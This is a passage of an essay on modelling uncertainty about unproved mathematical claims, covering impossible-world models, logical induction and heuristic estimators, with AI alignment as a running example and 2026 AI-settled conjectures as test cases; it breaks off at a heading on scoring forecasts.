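The hard world in the small model initially contained C, C → S, S → A and ¬A. Finding the contradiction took two steps, so the world was only subtly impossible, but it was also incomplete, because it contained neither S nor ¬S. Adding S produces a one-step contradiction with S → A and ¬A, and adding ¬S produces one with C and C → S. A complete world has a truth value for every line of the proof, so the error has to occur at some particular line.

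Bjerring counts a few compound moves as single steps, but the argument still works if agents can take some other small number of steps. The proof covers only propositional logic, though Bjerring expects similar results for stronger logics. David Lewis had seen the difficulty earlier. He wrote to the logician Graham Priest that the useful impossibilities all seem to require a distinction between subtle and blatant ones, and that he didn't understand this distinction.

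However, a contradiction that is one step away may still be hard to find. A complete world contains infinitely many sentences, and if it describes a training run incorrectly, the contradiction may be in one sum among trillions. Someone could know all the rules and search for years without finding it. Bjerring defines "blatant" by the length of the shortest proof, without counting the search needed to find that proof, so the theorem doesn't show that a person of ordinary ability could rule out every complete impossible world.

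Anyone who accepts Bjerring's definition can still avoid the theorem by allowing incomplete worlds, but these also have problems. In *Problems in Epistemic Space*, Bjerring examines Mark Jago's proposal to rank impossible worlds by how many steps it takes to derive a contradiction from them. An agent who can carry out n steps rules out the worlds that need n or fewer. If the worlds are complete, one step is always enough, so the ranking doesn't distinguish between them.

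If some worlds are incomplete, we have to decide whether an agent can rule out a world that contains only "It is raining and it is cold". This world lacks "It is raining", which follows in one step. If the agent can rule out every world that lacks a one-step consequence of its sentences, the agent is logically omniscient again. This is because when a world lacks something provable from its sentences, the first line of the proof that it lacks follows in one step from lines it contains, so the agent can rule that world out too. But if the agent can't rule such worlds out, the agent may not believe even "If it is raining, then it is raining". The small model is an example of this second option, because the hard world stayed open at the start even though it lacked S, which was one step away.

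### Counting steps or seconds

Bjerring and Skipper conclude that no restriction on worlds will capture an agent who is competent but not omniscient. They allow every kind of impossible world and describe competence separately, as an ability to move from one state of belief to another. They write ⟨n⟩Bψ for "the agent believes ψ after some n steps of reasoning". This formula is true if each open world can be extended to one that contains ψ by adding sentences that follow within n steps.

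The main theorem gives the number of steps needed to reach a belief by modus ponens. If someone can reach the belief that p in one step and the belief that p implies q in two, they can reach the belief that q in 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, counting modus ponens as the last. In the small model, the person believes C and both results from the start, so they can reach A in two steps. An agent is competent if they can reach every consequence that lies within some small number of steps.

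This avoids the collapse, because the agent doesn't believe the easy consequences until they draw them. It also means they lack many beliefs we would normally say they have. Unlike inferences under Solaki's rule, inferences in this model only add sentences. After two steps the hard world contains both A and ¬A, but the agent still hasn't ruled it out. They believe A because both worlds now contain it.

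Jago's later work accepts that every agent who isn't omniscient misses some easy consequence of their beliefs, but holds that it is always indeterminate which one. Bjerring and Skipper reply by describing a simple machine that believes p₁, p₁ → p₂, p₂ → p₃ and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only easy consequence of its beliefs is p₂, so if the machine misses an easy consequence, that consequence is determinately p₂.

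Soysal makes two objections to the dynamic model. One is that people already believe what they can immediately work out. Ola has never thought about the sum 19,822 + 2, but she would answer 19,824 as soon as someone asked. It seems wrong to say that she starts to believe this only when asked. On a common view, to believe something is to be disposed to act on it, and Ola has that disposition before anyone asks.

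The other objection is that the length of a proof is a poor measure of difficulty. A short proof can be hard to find if there are many possible steps to try. The dynamic model guarantees that a short proof exists, but the agent may not find it. People can also know a result without working through its proof. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, but many people who couldn't prove it know the theorem is true because they have heard so from mathematicians.

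In Soysal's own model, each agent has an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?" when given a sentence. Let ε be a short time, such as a few seconds. A world is open to the agent if it contains every sentence that gets a "yes" within ε and no sentence that gets a "no" within ε. The agent believes a sentence if it is true in every open world. Since any list of sentences counts as a world, one open world contains only the sentences that get a "yes" within ε, so the agent believes exactly those sentences. Knowledge also requires the answer to be correct.

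Competence is then a set of conditions on the algorithm. For example, if it accepts A in i seconds and B in j seconds, it should accept "A and B" within i + j + k seconds, for some small k. Suppose the time limit for belief, ε, is 5 seconds, i and j are both 3, and k is 1. The agent believes A and believes B, but may not yet believe "A and B", because accepting it could take 7 seconds. The times add up along a chain of easy steps, so these conditions don't make the agent logically omniscient.

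In the small model, someone who could connect the two results within a few seconds already believes A, so they have already ruled out the hard world. If the question were about the outcome of a vast training run, they could not answer it quickly, so they would not have ruled out either world.

One drawback of the model is that ε has no natural value, and Soysal accepts that it varies with the context. The model also has an odd consequence. If the algorithm gives no quick answer to either A or ¬A, nothing excludes a world that contains both, so a person who can't tell whether alignment is easy or hard must leave open a world where it is both. Soysal doesn't think this is clearly a problem, because the person can still reject the single sentence "A and not A". But it suggests that the worlds explain little about what the agent believes, because the algorithm's answers determine the beliefs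 and the open worlds are then constructed to match.

The algorithmic model seems better for describing what someone believes about alignment at a given moment, since a researcher's opinion depends on memory and testimony as well as proofs. The dynamic model, with Solaki's rule for closing worlds, is better for describing what a proof changes.

### Adding probabilities

To represent credences as well as beliefs, we can give each world a weight, with the weights summing to 1. The credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true. If the easy world has weight 0.6 and the hard world 0.4, the person has a 40% credence that alignment is hard. When a proof rules out the hard world, its weight moves to the easy one, and the credence falls to 0.

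The weights on sets of worlds obey the probability axioms. But Ω, the set of all worlds, now includes an impossible one, so a mathematical truth doesn't have to hold in every world in Ω or have a credence of 1. A reasoner can therefore have 40% credence in something that may be impossible, although this doesn't settle where the weights should come from.

More permissive models allow worlds that contain both A and ¬A, so the credences in A and ¬A can sum to more than 1. Suppose that the easy world has weight 0.5, the hard world has 0.3, and a world that contains both A and ¬A has 0.2. The credence in A is then 0.7 and the credence in ¬A is 0.5, for a total of 1.2.

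A deeper problem is that no sentence can express most of the propositions in such a model. Probability theory normally requires that if a set of worlds has a probability, so does its complement, the set of all the other worlds. With possible worlds only, the complement of the worlds where A is true is the set where ¬A is true. If every list of sentences counts as a world, this no longer holds, because some worlds contain both A and ¬A and others contain neither. No other sentence can replace ¬A, because for any sentence B, some worlds contain both A and B and others contain neither.

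So for every proposition that a sentence expresses, there is at least one that no sentence expresses. Anyone with a 40% credence in "alignment is hard" also has a 60% credence in a proposition that nobody can state, and that differs from "alignment is not hard". No sentence expresses the overlap of two propositions either. The worlds that contain both A and B differ from the worlds that contain "A and B", since an impossible world can have the two sentences without their conjunction. It's hard to believe that most of what people have credences about is impossible to put into words, though perhaps a few thoughts are.

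One remedy is to require every world to contain exactly one of A and ¬A, and to contain "A and B" exactly when it contains both A and B. Sentences can then express the complement of any set they express and the overlap of any two, but the worlds now obey the whole classical logic of "not" and "and". An agent might still make mistakes with "or" or "if", but never in an argument whose only logical words are "not" and "and", however complicated it is. Another remedy is to give probabilities only to the sets that sentences express. But many theorems that derive credences from a person's preferences or comparisons of likelihood assume that the complements and overlaps of those sets have probabilities too.

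The two-world model doesn't have this problem, because the complement of the easy world is the hard world, which ¬A expresses. The problem comes from allowing every list of sentences as a world. Someone interested in a few specific questions can work with a few worlds if they assume the agent has already ruled out the rest.

### Doing without impossible worlds

Robert Stalnaker defended the standard model, which uses only possible worlds. On this view, a proposition is a set of possible worlds, so there is only one necessary truth, the set of all possible worlds, and everyone believes it. Ola doesn't know that the sentence "6,299 is prime" expresses this truth. That is a contingent fact about language, since people could have used "prime" to mean something else, so she is uncertain which of several possible worlds she is in.

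Stalnaker combined this with the idea that a person's beliefs fall into separate fragments. Each fragment is logically closed, but the person may not have put them together. In the small model, C and C → S might belong to one fragment and S → A to another. The first fragment then includes S, but neither includes A. A proof works by joining the two. This plausibly explains how someone can believe every premise of an argument and still miss the conclusion.

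The part about language is harder to accept. Ola knows what "prime" means and how to read numerals, and these facts imply that the sentence is true. If she hasn't noticed, she has failed to draw a logical consequence, and that kind of failure is what the theory was meant to explain. Stalnaker can answer that the relevant facts belong to different fragments. Even so, on this view, a mathematician who spent a year proving that a training recipe works would have learned something about what a sentence means, but the discovery seems to be about the recipe. Bjerring also thinks Stalnaker's strategy faces serious problems.

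As Bjerring explains, David Chalmers calls something *strictly* epistemically possible for a person if it might be true for all they know, and *deeply* epistemically possible if it might be true before anyone knows anything. The deep possibilities make up the whole space, and learning narrows it down. The space includes some metaphysical impossibilities, such as gold with atomic number 78, because reasoning alone can't rule them out.

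Chalmers's space contains no worlds where a mathematical truth is false, because he assumes an ideal reasoner, as the usual definition of epistemic possibility does. If an easy world and a hard world differ only in the result of a training run, the space contains at most one of them. It can therefore represent the uncertainty of a perfect reasoner who lacks evidence, but not that of an ordinary person who hasn't done the calculation. Chalmers has written that finding a space for non-ideal reasoners that avoids both omniscience and "anything goes" is perhaps the biggest open problem in the area.

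## How to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims

Including impossible worlds lets us assign a 40% credence to a mathematical claim, but doesn't determine whether the credence should be 40% or 4%. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine this either, since it covers learning from observations, and a person can become more confident about a calculation just by thinking. We need a method that gives sensible probabilities before anyone has a proof, and moves them towards 0 or 1 as people find proofs.

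### Why respecting all of arithmetic is too much

An obvious repair uses the fact that arithmetic leaves some questions open. Peano arithmetic is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers, and if it is consistent, there are sentences that it can neither prove nor refute. We could give every provable sentence probability 1 and every refutable one probability 0, and be uncertain only about the rest. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call an assignment of probabilities P *coherent* if:

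- P(φ) = 1 whenever the axioms prove φ;
- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true.

The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment of probabilities amounts to a set of weights on the complete and consistent extensions of the axioms, each of which includes every provable sentence.

Coherent assignments are useless for uncertainty about computations because they give probability 1 to every provable statement. When a program halts, the step-by-step record of its run is a proof of its output. A coherent assignment therefore gives probability 1 to the correct output of every program that halts, even if the run takes a thousand years. The trillionth digit of pi is the output of such a program, and so is the result of a training run with a given recipe, data and seed. Coherence allows uncertainty only about sentences that no calculation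 could settle, and people's uncertainty about alignment is not of that kind.

No program can compute a coherent assignment, so some researchers settled for a weaker requirement. In 2012 Abram Demski described a program that repeatedly revises its probabilities, which approach a coherent assignment in the limit. But coherence in the limit doesn't restrict the probabilities a program gives before a proof arrives, which is when people need a forecast. A program could give 100% to both "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until the calculation finishes, and then correct itself.

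*Inductive Coherence* therefore adds a condition about patterns. Suppose a fast program writes out triples of sentences, and exactly one sentence in each triple is provably true. The sum of the probabilities assigned to the nth triple at stage n must then approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are too long for anyone to have found by that stage.

### Losses that a bounded reasoner could have seen

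The Dutch book argument also demands too much. According to the argument, credences that break the probability axioms are irrational because they lead people to accept bets that lose money in every possible world. Ian Hacking, in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), questioned which worlds should count. If only the actual world counted, every losing bet would be irrational, which confuses the rational choice with the one that turns out best. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, argues that counting only the logically possible worlds is a similar mistake, because a person may not be able to tell which worlds those are. Hacking instead counts the *personally possible* worlds, which are those the person has not ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means.

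Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi has left ten worlds open, one for each possible digit. A $10 bet that pays $100 if the digit is 7 wins in one of them and loses in the other nine, so the person can't see a guaranteed loss. But someone with credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 and $30 for bets that each pay $100. If they know that exactly one of the two is true, they lose $5 in every world they have left open. Hacking's version rules out the second person's credences but allows the first person's bet, which seems right.

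An argument about accuracy reaches the same conclusion. If the penalty is the squared error summed over the ten digits, then credences of 1/10 have a penalty of 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90 whichever digit is correct. Being certain of 7 has a penalty of 0 if the digit is 7 and 2 if it isn't. No other set of credences has a penalty below 0.90 in all ten worlds.

This doesn't excuse every kind of ignorance. Pettigrew suggests judging ignorance by the value of the missing information, using a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good. For example, if the prize for naming the digit is $100, a guess is worth $10 on average and a calculation is worth $100. Guessing is foolish if the calculation costs $1, but sensible if it costs $500.

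Hacking put no limits on which worlds can be personally possible. He thought that even requiring people to draw conclusions by modus ponens would lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge". He suggested that people should at least avoid losing to a bookmaker who knows no more than they do. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this makes a person rational as long as they haven't noticed their own incoherence, however obvious. Someone could have a credence of 0.9 in both "alignment is easy" and "alignment is hard", and be rational by this standard because they had never compared the two.

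### Credences that change with reasoning

Daniel Garber proposed a different weakening in 1983. In his version, a person has credences only in the sentences relevant to their current problem, and "A entails B" counts as a simple sentence with its own credence. Einstein could then become more confident in general relativity by learning that it entails the drift in Mercury's orbit. Skipper and Bjerring reply in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents* that Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every logically true sentence built with "and", "or" and "not", and that these sentences can be enormously complicated even when the vocabulary is small.

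Their own proposal gives weights to the possible and impossible worlds in their earlier model of step-by-step reasoning, and a world keeps its weight when an inference adds sentences to it. In this invented example, S is "training favours simple goals" and A is "the system is aligned":

| Weight | At first | After one use of modus ponens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | S, S → A | S, S → A, A |
| 0.2 | S, S → A, A | No change |
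| 0.3 | ¬S | No change |

The credence in A rises from 0.2 to 0.7 without any new observation. Skipper and Bjerring prove a general result of this kind. If someone has credence x in one sentence, and a second sentence follows from it in n steps, then n steps of reasoning can bring their credence in the second to at least x. With n steps of reasoning, they can also become certain of any logical truth that has an n-step proof. Standard probability theory requires them to have these credences immediately, however large n is.

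Skipper and Bjerring also have to redefine conditional credence. The usual formula divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B, but an impossible world can contain A and contain B without containing the conjunction "A and B". They instead divide the weight of the worlds that contain both A and B as separate sentences by the weight of the worlds that contain B. Bayes' theorem still holds under this definition.

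Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model describes what people can infer but not what they should infer. Skipper and Bjerring answer that nobody should draw every conclusion they can, because most are trivial. That is a fair answer, but a bigger problem is that the model accepts any starting weights. Someone who is 90% confident, for no reason, that the trillionth digit of pi is 7 breaks none of its rules. Contradictory worlds also keep their weight, so someone who has proved that a system is aligned can still be 40% confident that it isn't.

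### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a rule that does rule out such credences, at least in the long run. The rule treats credences as market prices and requires that no fast program can make unlimited money by trading at them.

Each day in the market, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and has to buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents represents a credence of 40%. A slow but reliable process also publishes theorems. For example, by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

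A *trader* is a program that produces a strategy each day, specifying how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it needs on day n is at most a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. Such a trader can run for longer on later days, but not long enough to finish calculations whose running time grows exponentially in n.

We value a trader's holdings on day n in every *world*, meaning every way of labelling sentences true or false that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published so far. Many of these worlds contradict theorems of arithmetic that haven't been published yet. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds allowed on each day, never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The market is a *logical inductor* if no efficiently computable trader exploits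 it.

Suppose a market always prices shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a proof appears on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. Before the proof appears, the trader's shares could in principle be worthless, so by day 9 it has risked $4.50. On day 10 its ten shares, which cost $5, are certainly worth $10, and every later purchase adds 50 cents of profit. The trader can make unlimited profit at limited risk, so this market isn't a logical inductor.

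The definition resembles Hacking's suggestion, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge, but the bookmaker no longer has to be as ignorant as the bettor. Any betting strategy that a fast program can produce is allowed.

### Two traders

Suppose the market charges 40 cents for φ and 40 cents for ¬φ. One of the two must be true, so a trader who buys both for 80 cents has shares worth $1. The trader makes 20 cents even if nobody ever finds out which is true. If the prices were 60 cents each, the trader would sell both.

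The rules of the market require a strategy to change smoothly with the prices, so let this trader buy 1 − p − q shares of each, where p and q are the two prices, with a negative number meaning a sale. The shares are worth 1 − p − q dollars in total and cost (1 − p − q)(p + q), so the day's profit is

(1 − p − q)².

At 40 cents each, that is 4 cents a day. The trader can never lose money. In a logical inductor, its total profit must stay below some limit, which is only possible if p + q approaches 1. But p + q could still be 0.8 for the first million days, earning the trader $40,000. As long as its total profit later levels off, it doesn't exploit the market.

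Betting on the digits of pi takes a more careful trader. Suppose that each day the market prices the sentence "this digit of pi is a 7" for a digit so far out that no trader can calculate it in time, and that no fast program can predict such digits better than chance. If the price is 15 cents, a trader who sells a share makes 15 cents nine times out of ten and loses 85 cents the other time, an average gain of 5 cents.

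A run of sevens could ruin a trader who always sold the same number of shares. So this trader starts with $1, sells a tenth of a share for each dollar it has, and waits for the publications to settle each bet before making the next. Its funds grow by 1.5% when the digit isn't a 7 and shrink by 8.5% when it is. After 1,000 bets and 100 sevens, it has 1.015⁹⁰⁰ × 0.915¹⁰⁰, or about $92. It can never lose more than its first dollar, and its gains are unlimited. A similar trader would buy if the price were 5 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price must approach 10 cents. They also prove that for any sequence of sentences that is effectively random for the market in this way, the price must approach the frequency with which the sentences are true. Each digit's price still goes to $0 or $1 eventually, once the market can compute the digit.

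### How the algorithm sets prices

A definition like this might be impossible to satisfy, but Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies it. Each day, it takes four steps:

1. It works through a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, and considers the first n of them on day n.
2. It gives each trader a budget of b dollars, for every whole number b, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget in a world that is still open.
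3. It combines them all into one large trading firm, in which the kth trader with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b).
4. It looks for prices at which the firm's trades that day can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

The weights limit the firm's total loss to $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, because a fixed share of an unlimited gain is still unlimited.

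The fourth step uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies that if we move the points of a cube continuously without taking any outside it, at least one point ends up where it started. The prices of k sentences are a point in a k-dimensional cube. We move each point by raising each price by the number of shares the firm would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. By the theorem, there are prices that this leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these. The firm's gains over all days then add up to less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

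Traders' strategies have to change smoothly with price because of sentences like "today's price for this sentence is below 50 cents". This sentence is true and worth buying at 49 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, there might be no price at which they would stop trading. Smooth strategies guarantee that such a price exists, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for a sequence of such sentences approach 50 cents.

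### What the market learns

The proof of each main theorem about logical inductors shows that if the stated property failed, some trader could profit from the failure forever.

| Property | What holds | How a trader would profit otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of every sentence settles down | Buy below 40 cents and sell above 60, every time the price swings |
| Coherence in the limit | The final prices obey the probability axioms, and every theorem ends at $1 | Keep buying a published theorem that costs less than $1 |
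| Learning ahead of proof | If a fast program lists theorems, the price of the nth one on day n approaches $1 | Buy whenever the price is low and wait for the proof |
| Calibration | Of the sentences priced near 80 cents, about 80% are true, if that percentage settles down | Buy or sell every sentence in the group |

The market can learn to predict theorems before they are proved, so it does more than keep records. Suppose the theorem for day n takes 2ⁿ days to prove. If the market has learned the pattern by day 40, it prices that day's theorem near $1 about three billion years before the proof appears. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's position with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas without proofs. After checking enough of them, someone in Hardy's position could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

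The calibration theorem has an important condition, which matters when many sentences depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose the parity of one remote digit of pi decides one sentence, the parity of the next digit decides ten, the next a hundred, and so on. A probability of 50% is right for every sentence. But after a block of a billion sentences that all turn out true, nearly all the sentences to which the market assigned 50% have been true, so its record looks terrible. Something similar could happen in alignment if one unknown fact about learning decides how thousands of training runs turn out.

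Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, today's price matches the market's expectation of its later price. A person who follows the same rule doesn't expect their probability to rise or fall on average. If they think next year's research is equally likely to move their probability of a hard world to 70% or 10%, that probability should be 40% now.

A claim about every possible case, such as "no program of this kind is safe", may be true but have no proof from the axioms. Its market price then settles below $1, however many cases have been confirmed. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can both be coherent in the limit and become certain of every true generalisation as its examples accumulate.

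### One claim on one date

All these theorems are about infinite sequences or limits. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, it is still a logical inductor, because no trader can make an unlimited profit from one bad day. The same is true of any finite number of days. So the definition allows any price for a single sentence on a single day.

No program can calculate, for every theorem and every threshold below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the theorem's price stays above that threshold. If one could, we could tell whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while watching for its price to be at or below a threshold after the calculated day. This would eventually happen for any sentence that isn't a theorem, because its price settles below $1. But deciding provability is impossible, for the same kind of reason as deciding whether programs halt.

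The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". To test a set of prices for 300 sentences, it checks all 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of truth values.

Someone deciding whether to release a system wants a probability, by next month, for one sentence, such as "this recipe, with this data, gives a system that is safe to release". A logical inductor might assign that sentence a probability of 5% or 95% by then, and either is compatible with every theorem about logical inductors.

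We could place the claim in a sequence, for example by asking the same question about every training run a company does. If each result comes in before the next prediction is due, the market's average error on the sequence approaches zero. That could work for small models, which developers can train and test in a few weeks. It doesn't help with the first system capable of taking over, since no earlier system in the sequence could do so. The claim also belongs to many sequences, such as claims about the company's training runs, claims about new technologies and conjectures made by worried researchers, and the share of claims that are true may differ greatly between them. A logical inductor would eventually learn which patterns to trust, but a person with a deadline has to choose which sequence to use before learning that.

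I think it would be wrong to conclude that logical induction has nothing to offer here.

 

Unlike standard probability theory, it gives a precise sense in which a 40% credence in a mathematical claim can be part of good reasoning, but it doesn't provide the credence itself.

### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often use rough estimates to assign a probability to a single claim. For example, Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students but not whether that number is prime. The prime number theorem implies that the proportion of primes among numbers close to n is about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 6,299 is about 8.75, she can start with a credence of 1/8.75, or about 11%.

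She can then improve the estimate a little at a time:

| What Ola notices | Multiply by | Credence that 6,299 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 11% |
| It is odd | 2 | 23% |
| It isn't divisible by 3 | 3/2 | 34% |
| It isn't divisible by 5 | 5/4 | 43% |
| It isn't divisible by 7 | 7/6 | 50% |

Each multiplier comes from the share of numbers that pass the test. For instance, two thirds of numbers aren't divisible by 3, and almost all primes are among them, so passing the test raises the proportion of primes by a factor of 3/2. Ola treats the tests as independent and 6,299 as typical in every respect she hasn't checked. Her 50% has a justification that applies to this number today, unlike a logical inductor's price.

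In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn this kind of reasoning into a general theory. They treat two quantities as independent until someone gives an argument that they aren't. The estimate comes from the structure of the problem rather than from experiments or sampling. Neyman (2024) notes in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, more than twenty years before Andrew Wiles proved it.

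An argument of this type can justify high confidence without a proof, but its main weakness is that it treats the numbers involved as if they were random. For example, Fermat's last theorem implies that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Suppose b is no larger than a, so that b can be any whole number from 1 to a. Fourth powers near a⁴ are about 4a³ apart. If the sum is no more likely to be a fourth power than any other number of its size, each choice of b has at most about a 1/(4a³) chance of giving a solution, so each a gives at most about 1/(4a²) solutions on average. The expected number of solutions for all a above 1,000 is then at most about 1/4,000. Under that assumption, someone who had checked every case with a up to 1,000 and found no solution could be more than 99.9% confident that none exists.

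The same reasoning fails for cubes. It gives roughly 1/(3a) solutions to a³ + b³ = c³ for each a, and these fractions add up to infinity, so the estimate is infinitely many solutions. Leonhard Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. The equation's structure makes the sums behave quite unlike typical numbers, and you can't tell this from the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues want a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns an estimate. A natural requirement is that it should respect proofs, which Ola's method doesn't do. If she tests every prime up to 79 and finds that none divides 6,299, she has proved that 6,299 is prime, but multiplying all the factors in her method gives a probability of only 92%. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement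 that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. When Christiano and colleagues wrote, no known estimator had all the properties they wanted. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the good uses of the presumption without accepting spurious arguments.

True arguments can mislead if someone chooses which ones to present. The number 143 isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7, and from those four facts Ola's method gives an 88% credence that it is prime. But 143 is 11 × 13, and a person who wanted her to believe it was prime would tell her only those four facts. People who argue about alignment also choose which considerations to mention.

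A heuristic estimate for alignment would have to break the claim into parts. Suppose a system is safe only if five separate things go right in training, and each has a 90% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five go right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a single fact about inductive bias decides all five, the chance is 90%. With ten systems, each 90% likely to be safe, independence gives a 35% chance that all ten are safe. If a shared fact decides all ten, that chance is 90%, and there is a 10% chance that every one of them is unsafe. Nobody has shown which of these assumptions is closer to the truth, and the presumption of independence is only a default for people who have no argument either way. In alignment, there is at least one argument against it, since the same laws of learning apply to every training run.

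## Whether a probability for a hard world can be tested

One objection is that even a carefully argued estimate may carry no information. Once we hold the contingent facts fixed, alignment either is hard or isn't, so the true probability is 1 or 0. An estimate of 40% can't be exactly right, and no later event will prove it wrong either.

The objection applies equally to a coin that has already landed under a cup. Nothing about the coin is still open, but 50% is a sensible credence for someone who hasn't looked, and 90% isn't. With coins, though, we can compare someone's credences with thousands of tosses, whereas there is only one answer to whether alignment is hard in our world. To tell whether a number like 40% means anything, we can ask four questions:

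1. Is the claim definite, so that someone with unlimited computing power could say whether it is true?
2. Does the credence respond to evidence and arguments, by a reasonable amount?
3. Can anyone score it, alone or together with similar claims?
4. Would a better-informed reasoner have a reason to correct it?

A reasoner who had done every calculation would correct every credence to 0 or 1, so it is more useful to ask the last question about someone who knows only a little more. If a person who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi is 90% confident that it is 7, anyone who knows that the digits look random can correct them, but only someone who has found the digit can correct a credence of 10%.

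### Three conjectures from 2026

These tests are easiest to try in mathematics, because its claims are exact. In 2026, AI systems also settled several conjectures that people already had opinions about.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part 1/2. The zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Metaculus' *Riemann Hypothesis*, a 2021 essay on the forecasting website, put the probability that the hypothesis is true at 90%, in line with the site's users. In December 2024, the forecast from 63 people on Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* was 92%, assuming the question is settled by 2100. In a play-money market, *Is the Riemann hypothesis true, false or unprovable in ZFC?*, the probabilities were 89% for a proof from the standard axioms of set theory,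 7% for a disproof and 4% for neither.

One reason to believe the Riemann hypothesis is that it is equivalent to a claim about the whole numbers that no square above 1 divides. If each of these counts as +1 when it has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, the claim is that the total up to N grows barely faster than √N. We would expect the same growth if a coin toss decided each sign. Against the hypothesis, the mathematician J. E. Littlewood saw "no imaginable reason" for it to be true, and the primes are not random.

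Computers had found an enormous number of zeros with real part 1/2 and none elsewhere, but according to the essay, this evidence is weaker than it looks. Some properties of the zeros seem to depend on the logarithm of the logarithm of their height, which is about 3.4 at a height of ten trillion and only 5.4 at 10¹⁰⁰. All the zeros that anyone has calculated could therefore be atypical.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that an OpenAI model proved in October 2026 that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This proof should have made people more confident in the full hypothesis, because it ruled out some of the ways the hypothesis could fail. Suppose someone started at 92% and thought that, if the hypothesis was false, there was an even chance of a zero beyond 7/8. Their credence should have risen to 0.92/(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5), or about 96%.

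Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the hypothesis with the company's Claude model and published it on 20 November. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes it as an enormous proof of a more general statement, written only in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), reviewers from two Lean organisations checked its 17 million lines within a day and had "full confidence" in it.

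The unit distance conjecture, by contrast, turned out to be false. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for every ε > 0, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom and colleagues simplified the proof and got arbitrarily large sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, where ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of those colleagues, then raised ε to 0.014 (Computational Complexity, *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI*, 2026).

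Nobody seems to have published a probability for this conjecture beforehand, but most experts believed it. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, recalls that his probability of its being false was "quite low" and thinks this was the common view. He wrote this after the disproof, and "quite low" could mean 20% or 2%, so his recollection is a poor substitute for a recorded forecast.

Gowers held this view because the conjecture implies another of Erdős's conjectures, about the number of different distances between points, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had almost completely proved. A claim normally becomes more likely when one of its consequences turns out to be true. The decades without a counterexample were probably weaker evidence than they seemed, because few people had looked for one. Thomas Bloom points out that most people had probably been trying to prove the conjecture, and Gowers,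 who had thought about the problem a little, never considered trying to disprove it.

A better-informed reasoner would have had grounds to be somewhat less confident in the conjecture than the experts were, but would have had to do most of the work of the disproof to justify a credence near 0. The counterexample uses infinite towers of number fields, which are familiar in algebraic number theory but not in the geometry of point sets. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had looked for one as hard as they later studied the AI's proof. But Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, had briefly tried to build one from number fields and failed.

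The third case, the Jacobian conjecture, concerns polynomial maps from a space to itself. The conjecture was that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable model had found a counterexample, which refutes the conjecture in three or more dimensions but not in two. There seems to be no public forecast to compare with this result.

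### Scoring the forecasts

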